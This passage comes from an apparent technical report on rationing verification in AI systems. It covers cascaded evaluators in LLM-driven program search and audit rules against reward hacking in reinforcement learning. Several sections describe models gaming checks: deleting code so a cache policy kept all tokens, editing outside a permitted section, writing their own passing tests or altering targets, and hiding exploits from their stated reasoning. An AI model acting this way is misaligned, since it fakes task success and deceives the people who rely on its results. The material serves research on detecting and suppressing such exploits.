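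The method learns slowly about checks it seldom picks. If it uses a check 20% of the time and randomly audits 10% of that check's confident decisions, it gets the outcome for only one in 50 of the confident decisions the check would make if always used, so it has to give each outcome 50 times the weight. Hajihashemi and Shen report that the method was more accurate, at lower cost, than Selective Strong Verification with either of two cheap checks alone on mathematics, logic and factual questions.

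The algorithm also combines each check's score with the share of other candidates for the same question that gave the same answer. Agreement is a useful sign when wrong candidates tend to give different answers, but it would mislead where many candidates share one exploit, as in the scheduling run described earlier. The error guarantee is still an average over all answers, and the system does not retract an accepted answer when a random check shows it is wrong.

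### When more checking lowers the success rate

Extra checks cannot turn a right decision into a wrong one when the final check is always right, but a weaker check can. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) studied agents that fix reported bugs in real software by searching files, editing code and running tests. A small model scores each action the agent proposes. If the score is below a threshold, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks one to carry out. The paper calls this comparison verification, although no trusted final check follows it.

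On 202 tasks, the version of the verifier trained only to give scores worked best when it checked the fewest steps. The agent resolved 72.28% of the tasks when this verifier checked 0.47% of steps. When it checked every step, the agent resolved 67.16%, slightly less than the 68.48% it resolved with no verifier.

Zou and colleagues conclude that training mainly taught the small model when to ask for alternatives, and did not make it better at every choice among them. They suggest this may be because the training examples contrasted actions from weak and strong models, with near-duplicates removed, whereas in use all the alternatives come from the same agent and may differ only slightly. A model that can tell a good action from a poor one may do little better than chance when choosing between two similar ones, and it has to make that choice constantly when every step is checked.

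The gain over using no verifier is less certain than it appears from the headline figures. The agent took about 58 steps per task without a verifier, so checking 0.47% of steps means about one check every four tasks. The gain of 3.8 percentage points is about eight tasks, and the paper gives a spread of ±3.5 points for the result without a verifier. Zou and colleagues also chose the thresholds using these same tasks, which they had picked because the outcomes varied a lot.

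On the full set of 500 tasks, the gain was smaller. The same version raised the share resolved from 75.47% to 76.93% while checking 0.45% of steps. The best version reached 77.20% by checking 3.43% of steps and cost 9% more. When the agent's own large model judged alternatives at every step, the agent resolved 75.27% at more than three times the original cost. The evidence that checking every step is poor value is therefore stronger than the evidence that rare checks help much.

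Which steps are checked may matter more than how many. In single runs on the 500 tasks, the agent resolved 76.6% when only the closing phase of each task (4% of steps) was checked. It resolved 75.0% when every fifth step was checked, slightly less than with no checks. Telling the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals, and asking it to make them diverse, lowered the share much more, to about 70%. Zou and colleagues think the demand for alternatives interfered with the agent's usual way of exploring and repairing the code.

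## Staged evaluation in automated program search

The scheduling exploits described earlier came from evolutionary searches, where a program that fools the evaluator can become the parent of many others. In each round, a language model edits an existing program, an evaluator runs and scores the new program, and the system stores it in an archive. The system then picks the next parents from the archive, mostly from the high scorers.

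### Evaluation cascades in AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's version of this loop. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe its optional evaluation cascade, for which the user supplies sets of test cases of increasing difficulty. A new program moves to the next set only if it has done well enough on all the earlier ones. The system also tries each program on a small scale first to filter out faulty ones.

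Early rejection matters because AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 compute-hours on evaluating a single program.

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides the evaluator into three gates. Validation checks for syntax errors and security violations without running the program's main logic. Verification runs the program in an isolated environment and counts the functional tests it passes. Evaluation measures performance, such as speed or memory use, once the program has been found correct.

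A program that fails validation skips the other two gates and receives a large fixed penalty, such as −10¹², and zeros for performance. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* suggests −10,000 or −100,000 instead, and notes that AlphaEvolve ignores programs with such scores. The exact number hardly matters, as long as no program can offset it with other scores.

Verification gives partial credit. A program that passes four out of five tests should get 0.8 instead of no score, because it may be one edit away from working. Partial credit is risky if high performance can make up for a failed test. If an evaluator multiplied performance by the share of tests passed, a program that ran four times as fast as a correct one by skipping most of its work, but failed one test in five, would score 3.2 times as high. The three-gate design avoids this by measuring performance only for correct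 programs. Google Cloud also recommends subtracting a large penalty for failed verification to prevent exploits.

### A search for cache-eviction policies

While a language model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a cache. For long prompts, the cache can take up more memory than the model itself, so engineers use an eviction policy to decide which tokens to drop. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for better policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. They scored each policy out of 100 on RULER, a benchmark of tasks such as finding a fact in a long text.

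| Stage | Test | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Syntax and imports | No errors |
| 1 | 2% of RULER | A score of at least 45 |
| 2 | 5% of RULER, or 10% in some runs | No fixed score |

The archive is a grid that sorts programs by length and by how different their code is, and each cell holds at most one program. A program that completes stage 2 enters its cell if the cell is empty or it outscores the program already there. The archive score gives one quarter of the weight to the stage 1 score and three quarters to the stage 2 score. The run that produced the published policy used 5% of RULER at stage 2. The paper is inconsistent about which other runs used 10%.

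In the longest run, which had 1,500 iterations, about 12% of the generated programs (roughly 180) passed the cascade and entered the archive. Poudel and colleagues estimate that the cascade used about an eighth of the computing time that fully evaluating every program would have taken.

Eight is about 1/0.12, which suggests that the estimate counts only the stage 2 tests avoided. But every program also has to go through stage 1. If stage 1 costs $c_1$ per program, stage 2 costs $c_2$, and a share $p$ reaches stage 2, the saving is a factor of

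$$\frac{c_2}{c_1+p\,c_2}.$$

The paper reports that stage 1 takes 60 to 90 seconds and stage 2 takes 300 to 450, about five times as long. If 12% of programs pass stage 1 ($p$ = 0.12), the saving is about threefold. It could not reach eightfold with these times even if stage 1 rejected every program, because stage 1 alone takes a fifth as long as stage 2.

The share that reached stage 2 is also uncertain. One appendix gives the stage 1 pass rate as 12%, and another gives it as 30% to 40%. At 35%, the saving would be only 1.8-fold. All these figures are rough, because the run took about three weeks, or 20 minutes per iteration, which is several times longer than the stage times imply.

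### Good programs that the first stage drops

The claimed saving counts every rejection as a gain, even when stage 1 wrongly dropped a good program. The team could have estimated how often this happened by sending a random 5% of the 1,320 rejected programs to stage 2. Those 66 tests would have taken about seven hours, compared with roughly 50 hours for the whole cascade at the same stage times. If none of the 66 had been good, the team could have been fairly confident that stage 1 had dropped fewer than about 60 good programs.

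A search can also discard a mediocre program whose edited versions would have been good. In another experiment, Poudel and colleagues started from a simple policy with a single signal and ran 500 iterations. No program reached the threshold of 45, and the best scored 6.2. Since only programs that reach the threshold enter the archive, the search could build only on its starting program. A lower threshold might have let it improve in small steps, or might have filled the archive with useless programs. In one-off screening, a team can judge a threshold by the good candidates it rejects, but in program search the team also has to consider which programs are worth editing.

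### An exploit that passed both stages

Two of the shorter runs produced policies that were supposed to discard 88% of the cache but scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, compared with 95.7 for the model with its whole cache. Poudel and colleagues inspected the tokens and found that both policies kept all of them. The language model had deleted the few characters of code that cut a sorted list down to its top entries, so the function returned the whole list.

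Stages 1 and 2 both measured answer quality without counting the tokens kept, so Stage 2 repeated Stage 1's mistake despite using more data. With the missing code restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with about 84.5 for the published policy.

The same exploit appeared in the longest run. At iteration 1,073, the best program was legitimate and scored 90.7 at stage 2, close to the published policy's score at the same compression. By iteration 1,264, a program that kept the whole cache had replaced it with a score of 95.6, and the search did not retain the earlier program. This time the language model had rewritten code outside the section it was supposed to edit. Comments in the file marked the section's boundaries, but OpenEvolve's default prompt did not mention the boundaries and the software did not enforce them.

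The researchers noticed the exploit because its score almost equalled the score without compression. A less extreme version would have been harder to spot. The published policy scores 94.0 when it keeps 25% of the cache and about 84.5 when it keeps 12%, so a program that kept twice the cache it was allowed could have gained more than nine points without coming near the uncompressed score.

The remedy was to count the retained tokens at every stage and treat a wrong count as invalid output rather than a low score. Counting takes almost no time compared with a five-minute benchmark, and it would also catch the less extreme version.

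### How one exploit multiplies

The condition on the number of finalists assumes a constant exploit rate, but in a search, exploits can reproduce. Suppose an archive holds 100 programs, one of them an exploit, and 100 new programs replace them in each generation. If an exploit is three times as likely as an honest program to become a parent, and each child keeps its parent's behaviour, the expected share of exploits after $t$ generations is roughly

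$$\frac{3^t}{3^t+99}.$$

That is 8% after two generations, 45% after four and 88% after six. The language model had to produce the exploit only once.

The stage at which programs enter the archive therefore strongly affects the risk of admitting an exploit. Suppose the model produces a new exploit once in every 500 programs, the early stage misses all of them, and a later stage misses one in ten. A run of 1,500 programs then produces three new exploits on average. The chance that at least one enters the archive is 95% if the system admits programs after the early stage, and 26% if it waits until after the later stage.

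With the stricter rule, the chance also reaches 95% once the run is ten times as long. A later stage that misses the original exploit will usually miss its copies too, so it mainly helps by delaying the first leak. If the two stages share a flaw, the later stage doesn't delay the leak. The cache search already admitted programs only after stage 2, and it still admitted exploits.

A team could admit programs early and apply the later test only to the winners at the end. The test would then keep exploits out of the final selection, but by then most of the archive might be copies of one exploit, and the team would have used up its search budget on them. If the team instead admits programs only after they pass the later test, the search has to wait for results or keep editing older parents. If that test takes a day and the model writes a program every minute, the model will write 1,440 programs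 before the first result arrives.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes a system that adds a different kind of check before admission. After the evaluator scores a program, a second coding agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. The system bars flagged programs from becoming parents. The paper also reports that more capable models produced exploits more often, so a check that was adequate for one model may be inadequate for a more capable one.

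In a task that involved packing circles into a square, the same study found that, with a fixed number of tokens, putting more thought into fewer programs gave better results than generating many programs quickly. Where this holds, late admission also requires less checking because there are fewer programs.

The reviewing agent needs to read the code, not just the explanation from the agent that wrote it. In coding experiments in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), models submitted code that contained an exploit while their reasoning omitted it or presented it as legitimate. Exploits can also spread to programs that do not descend from the one containing the exploit. AlphaEvolve's prompts include several earlier programs as examples, so a system should keep known exploits out of both the prompts and the pool of parents.

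### Numerical checks in mathematical searches

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and found that it sometimes exploited flaws in the checks. Some checks tested only a finite set of points for a condition that was supposed to hold everywhere. Others relied on cheap language models, whose answers were not dependable.

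As an example of the first flaw, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at points 0.001 apart. A function that dips below zero only between those points will pass. A finer grid leaves less room for this but does not rule it out. But if the slope never exceeds 10 in size, the function's value at any point is at most 0.005 below its value at the nearest grid point. Requiring a value of at least 0.005 at every grid point therefore guarantees that the function is never negative. This also rejects some valid functions, which is often acceptable when a single exploit can dominate a search.

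AlphaEvolve's search method made such flaws easier to find. For many problems, Georgiev and colleagues had it write search programs instead of the mathematical objects themselves. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to look for the best object it could. In that time it could run millions of objects through the evaluator, so a single call to the language model could lead to the discovery of even a very rare flaw.

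Each new program also started from the best object found so far. A false record could therefore pass between programs that shared no code, and a real improvement on the true record would look like a failure. A team that finds such a flaw has to delete the object as well as the program that produced it.

For one construction, the researchers added a much stronger final check. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved that the construction worked, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that Lean could verify. This removes the risk of numerical error in the result, but it happens after the search, so it cannot stop a search from wasting time on a false record.

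### Refitting the cheap evaluator

Late admission is least practical when the later test is a long simulation or a physical experiment. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses lightweight evaluators to decide which programs to test, but a program can become a parent only after a real evaluation finds it valid.

If the low-compute evaluator never changes, its scores can become misleading. In one search for brighter fluorescent proteins, the evaluator was trained on sequences close to the natural one. As the search moved further away, predicted scores rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

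In *Janus*, a language model uses domain knowledge to write the fast evaluators as programs. The system fits their adjustable parameters to real results and refits them when a new batch arrives. It also prompts the language model for new evaluators, and selects them mainly by whether the few programs they rank highest include the best ones. Average accuracy matters less because only the top-ranked programs get a real evaluation.

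The system keeps several evaluators and adjusts the weight of each according to how its recommendations turn out. When it chooses programs for real evaluation, it also gives some weight to uncertainty and novelty. Occasionally it sends a program for real evaluation without ranking it first. Like the random checks on confident decisions in the previous section, this can reveal good programs that all of the evaluators would have dropped.

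Liu and colleagues compared this with a simpler search that used only real evaluations, over three runs per task. The table shows how many real evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of the simpler search's final improvement.

| Task | No cheap evaluators | *Janus* |
|---|---|---|
| Fast battery charging | 82 | 32 |
| Network queue management | 222 | 100 |
| Optical filter design | 48 | 40 |
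| Chemical reactor control | 15 | 3 |
| Delivery of perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

*Janus* reduced the number of evaluations by an average of 59.1% per task. The two largest percentage reductions come from tasks where the simpler search needed only 15 and 29 evaluations, so *Janus* saved 12 and 24. In total, it used 180 evaluations instead of 396 across the five tasks, a 55% reduction.

A low-compute evaluator can make the search worse if it predicts poorly. Liu and colleagues tried a standard statistical model that predicts a program's quality from the similarity of its code to earlier programs. On four of the five tasks, the search did worse with this model than with no low-compute evaluators. Similar code can behave very differently, as in the cache exploit, where deleting a few characters changed the program's behavior.

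Updating the evaluators seems to help, although the evidence comes from few runs. When *Janus* stopped writing new evaluators, its final improvement fell from 6.0% to 5.2% on the network task and from 656% to 430% on the optical one. The full system's improvement on the optical task varied by about 120 percentage points in either direction.

In *Janus*, a program that exploits a flaw in a fast evaluator wastes a real evaluation, but it cannot become a parent unless the real evaluation has the same flaw. The protection therefore depends on the real evaluation, which was itself a computer simulation in all five tasks.

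### Breeding from lucky programs

A search can also go wrong without exploits, by choosing parents that scored well by luck. In *EvoRank*, Patel and Patel (2026) studied this problem in a search for programs that rank hotels for people planning a trip. The evaluator trained and scored each program on a small set of 8,000 queries, which took 5 to 40 seconds. A broken program, such as one that exceeded its time limit, got a score of zero, and an explanation of the failure went into the next prompt.

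In the first set of runs, the language model could change only the training objective, the formula that determines which errors a ranking model learns to correct. Scores on the small set improved steadily. Patel and Patel then rescored the winners on 60,000 queries that the search had never used. The best objective beat its starting version by 0.0002 on a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1, a difference that chance could easily explain. A random search with the same budget did at least as well.

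This happened because most individual changes had a true effect of less than 0.005, while the margin of error on the small set was 0.007 to 0.009. The highest score therefore mostly reflected luck, as with the small test sets in Hu and Tang's experiments. Giving the language model expert advice or more detailed feedback did not help the gains carry over to new queries. Increasing the number of queries used for scoring from 1,600 to 6,000 halved the noise and tripled the gain that carried over.

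Before the second set of runs, Patel and Patel introduced a test that a search must pass before anyone spends money on a language model for it. Someone builds one promising program by hand, and the search goes ahead only if that program's gain exceeds the noise by a set margin. They applied the test to a wider search that could also change the data features and the combination of models. The hand-built program gained 0.013, which was enough to pass.

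Building that program also exposed flaws in the evaluation before the search could exploit them. One feature described each hotel by its past booking rate, which let the ranking model memorise the answers it was meant to predict. The usual correction of leaving out the booking in question made the leak worse because the small change in the rate revealed the missing answer. Calculating each rate from separate groups of queries solved the problem.

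About 70% of the gains in the wider search remained after the rescoring. The best of the three runs improved by 0.018 on the small set and by 0.013 on the unseen queries, and all three beat a carefully tuned standard method. The advance test had correctly predicted that this search could find real improvements, but two searches on one dataset are weak evidence that the test is reliable.

The cache search would have benefited from a similar comparison. Its last run chose among programs using 5% of the benchmark, and improved on a starting program's score of roughly 91.2 by about 0.2 points. Poudel and colleagues credit most of the progress to changes they made to the inputs and the starting program between runs.

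Rescoring the winners at the end is too late to stop the search from breeding new programs from ones that scored well by luck. A small test set can also favour programs that lose their lead when more data is available. When Patel and Patel trained one of the discovered programs on the full dataset, it scored 0.4490, below the 0.4544 of the standard method with settings tuned at that scale. The discovered program won, with 0.4619, only after they gave it comparable settings. They propose adding a second stage inside the search loop that would rescore the survivors of the small test at full scale before the search selects among them.

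## Checking a fraction of passing answers during reinforcement learning

Exploits can spread through a model's weights as well as through an archive of programs. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, a check scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If this check passes an exploit, training makes similar exploits more common. The final check would expose them, but a training run produces thousands of answers, often too many to check this way.

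In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing which passing answers get a final check, or audit. In one of their two coding tasks, auditing a third of the passing answers at random left about half of all answers as exploits. Choosing the third by a simple rule instead brought exploits close to zero and took half as many audits in total.

### Why the cheap check's record is not enough

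Suppose 50% of a model's answers pass the initial check and 20% of those are exploits, so 40% of all answers are correct. After more training, 60% pass, but 40% of those are exploits. The pass rate has risen, but the share of correct answers has fallen from 40% to 36%.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a team cannot detect exploits of the cheap check from the training record alone, even if it logs every question, answer, verdict and weight update. The proof compares two cases that differ only in which passing answers are correct. The cheap check gives the same verdicts in both, so training proceeds identically and produces the same record. An adjustment that suppresses exploits in one case could therefore suppress correct answers in the other.

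A person can often recognise an exploit by reading the answer, but that reading is an additional check. Moya and colleagues show that audits can supply the information the initial check misses, provided that the resulting correction is stronger than the push towards exploits from the initial check's rewards. That push can grow during training, because exploits contribute more to each update as they become a larger share of the passing answers.

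### Why a lone exploit gets the largest push

Li and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that compares each answer with other answers to the same question. The model writes a group of $K$ answers, 16 in this example. To calculate an answer's *advantage*, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

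In the first task, the cheap check gives a reward $a$ of 3.5 for a pass and $b$ of 0.5 for a well-formed answer that fails. (Malformed answers get 0, and the examples below leave them out.) If $k$ of the $K$ answers pass, the advantage of each pass is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}.$$

| Passes among 16 answers | Advantage of each pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
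| 15 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0 |

An exploit that is the only passing answer in its group gets 15 times as much reinforcement as an exploit among 15 passing answers. The model therefore learns a lot from an exploit on a hard question, where honest attempts fail, while an exploit on an easy question gets no more reinforcement than the correct answers around it.

### Reversing the push

An exploit caught by the final check can be given the same reward as a failed answer, 0.5. In a group with four exploits and twelve failures, each exploit has an advantage of 1.68 without an audit. If the final check catches all four, all 16 rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so training on the group no longer reinforces the exploit but doesn't discourage it either. Exploits in unaudited groups still earn their full reward.

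Li and colleagues instead give a caught exploit a reward of $2b-a$, here −2.5, which is as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it. Each exploit in the example then has an advantage of −1.68, so the update pushes the model away from the exploit as strongly as it would otherwise have pushed towards it. The twelve failures each have an advantage of +0.56 because they are now the best answers in the group.

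The choice of reward matters most when a group contains no correct answers. If four of the twelve failures had been correct, the ordinary failure reward would have given each caught exploit an advantage of −0.56. The size of the penalty matters less because dividing by the standard deviation rescales it. In one training run, a reward of −0.25 also suppressed exploits.

### Choosing groups as a knapsack problem

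The selection rule sorts the groups from the fewest passes to the most, skipping those with none. It audits every pass in one group after another until it has used up the budget, which is a fixed share of all the passes in that training step. Suppose five groups have 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 passes, and the budget is a third of the 24, or eight audits. The first three groups take six audits. The fourth group has six passes but only two audits remain, so the rule audits the whole group with probability 2/6, which makes the expected total exactly eight audits.

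This is the usual solution to a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with the goods worth most per kilogram, taking only part of the last item. Here the capacity is the number of audits, and the value of auditing a group is how much it lowers the total advantage of exploits. Li and colleagues divide each group's total by its size. If all passes are exploits, auditing a group with one pass takes one audit and lowers the total by 0.47, while auditing a group with eight passes takes eight audits and lowers it by 0.97. Using those eight audits on eight single-pass groups would lower it by 3.75.

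By the optimality theorem, auditing the groups with the fewest passing answers first leaves the lowest expected total advantage on exploits. The theorem covers only rules that audit whole groups, choose them by pass count alone, and give every caught exploit the same reward. It also assumes that the distribution of exploits and correct answers in a group depends only on the group's pass count.

The most important condition is that the value per audit does not rise with the number of passes. This condition can fail if exploits concentrate in groups with many passes. In a simple model where a group's passes are either all exploits or all correct, an audit in a 12-pass group is worth more than one in a single-pass group only if the 12-pass group is more than 6.7 times as likely to contain exploits. Li and colleagues scored the rule 144 times on saved states of their models, and it was optimal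 in 123 cases and very close to optimal in the other 21.

The theorem covers a single update, so it doesn't prove that exploits will disappear over a whole run. One alternative rule, which could audit part of a group, lowered the exploits' total advantage more than the fewest-passes rule did. But it did worse in training, leaving 48% of answers as exploits, compared with 31% under the fewest-passes rule.

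### Two coding tasks

The first task comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). The model solves LeetCode programming problems, but it can also write its own test function, which the initial check runs. The final check runs the problem's real test suite.

The second task is *Countdown-Code*, which Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) based on an arithmetic game. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes both a solution file and a test file, so it can pass by changing the target to a number it has already reached. The final check compares the expression with the original numbers and target. Khalifa and colleagues wanted a task where the quick check has a realistic flaw but the true result is exact and easy to compute.

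They also found that exploits can get into a model before reinforcement learning begins. They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, kept those that passed the quick check, and trained smaller models to imitate them. About 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions they kept were exploits. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to exploit the test. After the imitation stage, several of the others did too, and one ended up exploiting it in over 96% of its answers.

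Li and colleagues used one small model for each task and began auditing after exploits had become common.

| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Answers per training step | 16 questions × 16 | 32 questions × 8 |
| Exploits at the start | 24.2% | 25.4% |
| Audit budget | 33% of passes | 28% of passes |
| Reward for a caught exploit | −2.5 | −0.8 |

Every run lasted 40 steps. The main comparisons used three seeds, meaning three runs with different random numbers, and many of the smaller comparisons used only one.

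### Results with the same penalty and budget

The next table shows the LeetCode results. All three kinds of audit used the reflected reward of −2.5 and the same budget rule.

| Audits | Exploits in the last ten steps | Average number of audits |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0–0.2% | 1,353 |
| Groups in random order | 36–52% | 2,575 |
| Single answers at random | 46–56% | about 2,650 |
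| None (one seed) | 53% | 0 |

The fewest-passes rule removed exploits within about ten steps. It also needed fewer audits, because the budget is a share of passing answers, and fewer answers pass once exploits disappear. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of its audits caught an exploit, compared with 44% to 46% when groups were audited in random order. Exploits in low-pass groups also tend to have larger advantages, so catching one has a larger effect on training.

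On problems the models had not trained on, exploits made up at most 0.3% of answers with the fewest-passes rule and 49% to 62% with random groups, while accuracy hardly differed between the two methods. In Countdown-Code, 50% of answers were exploits with random groups, which had only one run, compared with 0.08% with the fewest-passes rule. Accuracy on new problems was also 5.3 percentage points lower with random groups.

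Counting exploits understates how often the models defined their own tests. A LeetCode answer can do this and still solve the problem, in which case the final check rightly passes it and training reinforces the habit along with the solution. With random groups, 84% to 95% of late answers defined their own tests, compared with less than 0.4% under the fewest-passes rule. Exploits made up 2% of the random-group models' answers on the easiest third of one set of unseen problems and 32% on the hardest third. Nearly all the answers in both thirds defined their own tests, so a team that evaluated its model on easy problems would have missed the habit.

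The reward for a caught exploit mattered as much as the choice of groups. When Li and colleagues audited every passing answer but gave caught exploits the ordinary failure reward, exploits still made up 1.4%, 8.4% and 21.1% of answers late in training across three seeds. With the reflected reward, auditing every passing answer left no exploits. In single runs with the ordinary failure reward, exploits made up 46% of late answers when the eight groups with the fewest passes in each step were audited, no better than the 42% when eight random groups were audited.

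The fewest-passes rule left few exploits only when the audit budget was large enough. Auditing 10% of passing answers left 40% and 45% of answers as exploits in two seeds, while auditing 20% left at most 0.3%. The budget needed appears to depend on when audits begin. In one run where they began 40 steps later, a 20% budget left 31%.

To predict whether a design would work, Li and colleagues calculated the exploits' total advantage on about 1,000 questions before training. They predicted that exploits would nearly disappear if the total was negative and persist if it was positive. The prediction held in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance. But calculating the total requires a final check on every passing answer in the sample. One Countdown-Code sample of this size had 5,250 passing answers, nearly four times as many as were audited under the rule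 in a whole training run, so a team with scarce final checks would not have enough to make the prediction.

### The accuracy cost of unbiased corrections

The fewest-passes rule gives a biased update because it leaves exploits in high-pass groups with their full reward. Statisticians usually remove such a bias with inverse-propensity weighting, which the threshold-setting algorithm described earlier also applies to its random checks. To use it here, a team audits each pass with probability $p$ and multiplies the correction for each caught exploit by $1/p$.

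To match a full audit that gives caught exploits a reward $c$, the caught exploit's reward has to be

$$a+\frac{c-a}{p}.$$

In Countdown-Code, $a$ is 1.2, $c$ is −0.8 and $p$ is 0.28, so a caught exploit gets −5.94. An exploit's expected reward is then 0.28 × (−5.94) + 0.72 × 1.2, which is −0.8.

This works on average only if the algorithm doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Consider a group of eight answers with four exploits and four failures, in which an audit catches one exploit. The caught exploit's reward of −5.94 raises the standard deviation so much that its advantage is only −2.42, while the three uncaught exploits still get +0.59 each. Averaged over the possible audit outcomes, the exploits' total advantage is slightly positive, at 0.016, whereas a full audit would make it −0.468. Late in training, 19% of answers were exploits when the algorithm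 divided by the standard deviation, compared with 0.8% when it didn't.

Li and colleagues therefore ran the correction without that division. They also tested a group-level version from a blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, *Audit the group, not the patch* (October 2026), which corrects the advantages instead of the rewards. This version audits each group with probability $q$, calculates how a full audit changes each advantage, and multiplies the change by $1/q$.

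Both corrections reduced exploits in Countdown-Code to at most 2.2% of late answers. However, models trained with either correction solved fewer new problems than those trained with the fewest-passes rule in every seed.

| Method | Difference in accuracy from the fewest-passes rule, three seeds |
|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity correction for single answers | −6.1, −11.8, −7.3 points |
| Group-level correction | −8.0, −11.5, −10.0 points |
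| Full audit | +2.1, 0.0, −2.2 points |

Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the randomness of the estimates. The target of the corrections was not the problem, because both are meant to give the same update on average as a full audit, and the full audit scored within about two points of the fewest-passes rule. The full audit used about 5,000 final checks and the rule about 1,400.

The group of eight shows how large that randomness can be. Each exploit has an advantage of +0.94 without an audit and would have −0.94 with a full audit. With $q$ = 0.28, the group-level correction gives −5.75 if the group is audited and +0.94 if not. These values average to the full-audit advantage, but neither is close to it. The fewest-passes rule never magnifies a correction.

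Unfinished answers explain part of the gap. Some models trained with the corrections wrote answers that reached the length limit, but letting the models continue made almost none of those answers correct. Among finished answers, the fewest-passes rule still led in every comparison except one seed of the group-level correction.

On LeetCode, the group-level correction did about as well as the fewest-passes rule. It suppressed exploits in two of three seeds and left 3.4% in the third, with no detectable difference in accuracy. The accuracy result is weak evidence that the correction is harmless on LeetCode, since accuracy barely moved even when half the answers were exploits. At a 10% budget, where the plain rule had failed, a single run of the correction brought exploits down to 0.8%. Multiplying the rule's own corrections by 3.1 did the same. So a large correction can be useful when the budget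 is too small for an unmagnified one to outweigh the reward for unaudited exploits.

Li and colleagues also tried an adapted form of the correction that Moya and colleagues proposed, and exploits rose to 65%. This was not a fair test of the method, because the original form had ruined the model within one step in this setting and the adapted form lacks the original's guarantees. In Moya and colleagues' own language-model experiment, the method reduced exploits and raised correctness.

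### Fewest passes first or most passes first

Sakib and colleagues recommend the opposite order, with more audits going to groups with more passes. According to Li and colleagues, Sakib's team studied a fixed set of attempts by coding agents and wanted the lowest-variance unbiased estimate of the training signal that the full test suites would give.

Their objective assumes that the full-suite signal is the right target and that the attempts stay the same whatever the audits find. The fewest-passes rule assumes that a biased update is acceptable if it strongly discourages exploits now, and that exploits in high-pass groups will fade before they spread. They did fade with the reflected reward, but with the ordinary failure reward, the share of exploits in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%, and the low-pass groups then held no more exploits than randomly chosen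 groups.

Yet the aim of reducing variance does not by itself favour groups with many passes. The variance of each corrected advantage is

$$\frac{1-q}{q}$$

times the squared change from a full audit. If a group's passes are all exploits and some of its answers fail, the reflected reward changes its advantages by the same total squared amount, however many passes it has. But the cost of the audit rises with every pass. For a fixed budget, the variance is then lowest when $q$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so a group with one pass should get an audit three times as often as a group with nine.

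In one Countdown-Code run, Li and colleagues chose the audit probabilities for the group-level correction to reduce variance. These probabilities also fell as the number of passes rose. Accuracy on new problems was 6.8 points higher than with uniform probabilities and within 1.2 points of the fewest-passes rule. Choosing the probabilities took the 5,250 extra final checks mentioned above, which did not count towards the training budget.

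The audit order that minimizes variance therefore depends on which groups contain exploits and on how much an audit changes their advantages. Neither study compared the two orders in training, because Sakib and colleagues did not train a model and Li and colleagues did not test a most-passes-first rule.

A better way to choose groups could also save many audits. When Li and colleagues used the true results to pick the groups where an audit would change the most, one run matched the fewest-passes rule with 648 audits instead of 1,403. A real system can't do this, because it would need the final check's results before choosing what to check.

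### Small models and an easy final check

All this evidence comes from models with three or four billion parameters, trained for 40 steps after exploits had appeared. Li and colleagues did not test whether exploits return later or whether the rule works on larger models.

The final check in both tasks was also a program that could run on every answer, so the limited budget was a choice. The fewest-passes rule used an average of 1,353 audits per LeetCode run. The engineer from the running example, reading 20 programs a day, would need 68 days to audit one run. The results suggest a way to run long test suites on fewer answers, but human review would require a much smaller budget than any that worked here.

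The rule also depends on a reliable final check. Suppose a group has four exploits and twelve failures, and the final check catches only three of the exploits. Without an audit, the missed exploit has an advantage of 1.68. After the audit, the three caught exploits get −2.5, and the missed one's advantage rises to 2.25. If the model then stops producing the three kinds that the check can catch, and fails honestly instead, the missed exploit becomes the only pass in its group. Its advantage is then 3.75, more than double what it was without the audit, because the audit has suppressed the other exploits.

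### A stronger check that still made mistakes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied training in which no check is fully reliable. Their models answered open-ended medical and scientific questions, and another language model scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. The researchers compared a weak scorer, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used each scorer on every answer throughout a run, so the experiment tests the quality of checks, not how to ration them.

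Exploits were measured using the criteria that the scorer marked as satisfied for the current model's answer but not for the previous saved version's. A new credit counted as wrong if all three models on a panel of stronger judges rejected it.

| Scorer during training | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
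| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

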